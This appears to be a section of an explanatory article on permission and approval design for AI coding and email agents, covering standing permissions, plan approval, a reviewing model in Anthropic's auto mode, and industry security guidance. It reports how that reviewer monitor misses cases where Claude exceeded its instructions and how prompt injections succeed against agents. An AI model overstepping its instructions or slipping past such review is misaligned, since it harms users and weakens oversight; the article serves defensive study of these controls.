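Users often avoid approval prompts by giving the agent standing permission. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that an "always allow" button silently widens what the agent may do. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Most of those rules were broad enough to let almost any code run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts off.

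*Let the Agent Do It?* cautions against interpreting such habits as trust, because people may keep approving out of fatigue or pressure to finish. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests they had not simply stopped supervising.

### What developers have tried instead

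One alternative is to ask users to approve whole plans instead of individual actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of proposed plans but only 3% of individual actions. People evidently give plans more thought, although many of those rejections probably concern the approach to the work rather than its safety. A plan also can't cover actions the agent adds later.

A system can also store narrower permission decisions, as GAAP by Stanley and colleagues does. For example, the buyer could let the supplier receive the delivery schedule without giving the assistant general permission to send email.

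In Anthropic's auto mode, a second model reviews risky actions in place of the user. Software first scans whatever the agent's tools return and adds a warning if the text looks like a planted instruction. Before a risky action runs, the reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. It therefore doesn't read an attacker's email directly, and the agent can't argue for its action. If the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

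In the first published tests, Anthropic found that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. In the buyer's mailbox, it could likewise mistake "Sort this out with the supplier" for consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

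Anthropic later commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the comparison hardly tests auto mode's reviewer. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex are more informative, since attacks succeeded in 19.0% of attempts with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's automated review. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

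Automated review takes less of the user's attention, but it is harder to inspect. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner's analysis of 21 research proposals and five commercial agents. The analysis found that users often had to choose between answering repeated prompts and trusting a review they couldn't inspect.

### What official and industry guidance leaves open

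The published advice is largely consistent. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends restricting an agent to the data and actions it strictly needs and enforcing those limits outside the model. It also recommends having people confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions, and advises against relying on detection alone.

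OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, calls the underlying problem "excessive agency" and traces it to too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. *Zero Trust Architecture*, by the US standards agency NIST, predates today's agents but similarly recommends granting access for one session at a time, with the least privilege the task requires. OpenAI cites both in its guide for companies, along with a newer NIST initiative on standards for agents.

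What counts as one task is much less clear. The buyer might ask the assistant to reply to one email, or to handle the supplier until the parts arrive. The second request could justify months of access to her mailbox. The Frontier Model Forum lists granting permissions for each task and revoking them afterward as an open research question, partly because much of an agent's value comes from recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

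The advice on human approval has a similar gap. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approval prompts that people click through may create only an illusion of oversight, but it does not say how many a person can review properly, and it leaves each company to decide which actions are high-stakes.

OpenAI offers a more practical test, which is to find the most serious action the agent can complete before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. If the buyer's assistant can send email freely, that action might be a binding promise to the supplier, but if it can only write drafts, the worst it can do is write a bad one, as long as the buyer reads it before sending it.
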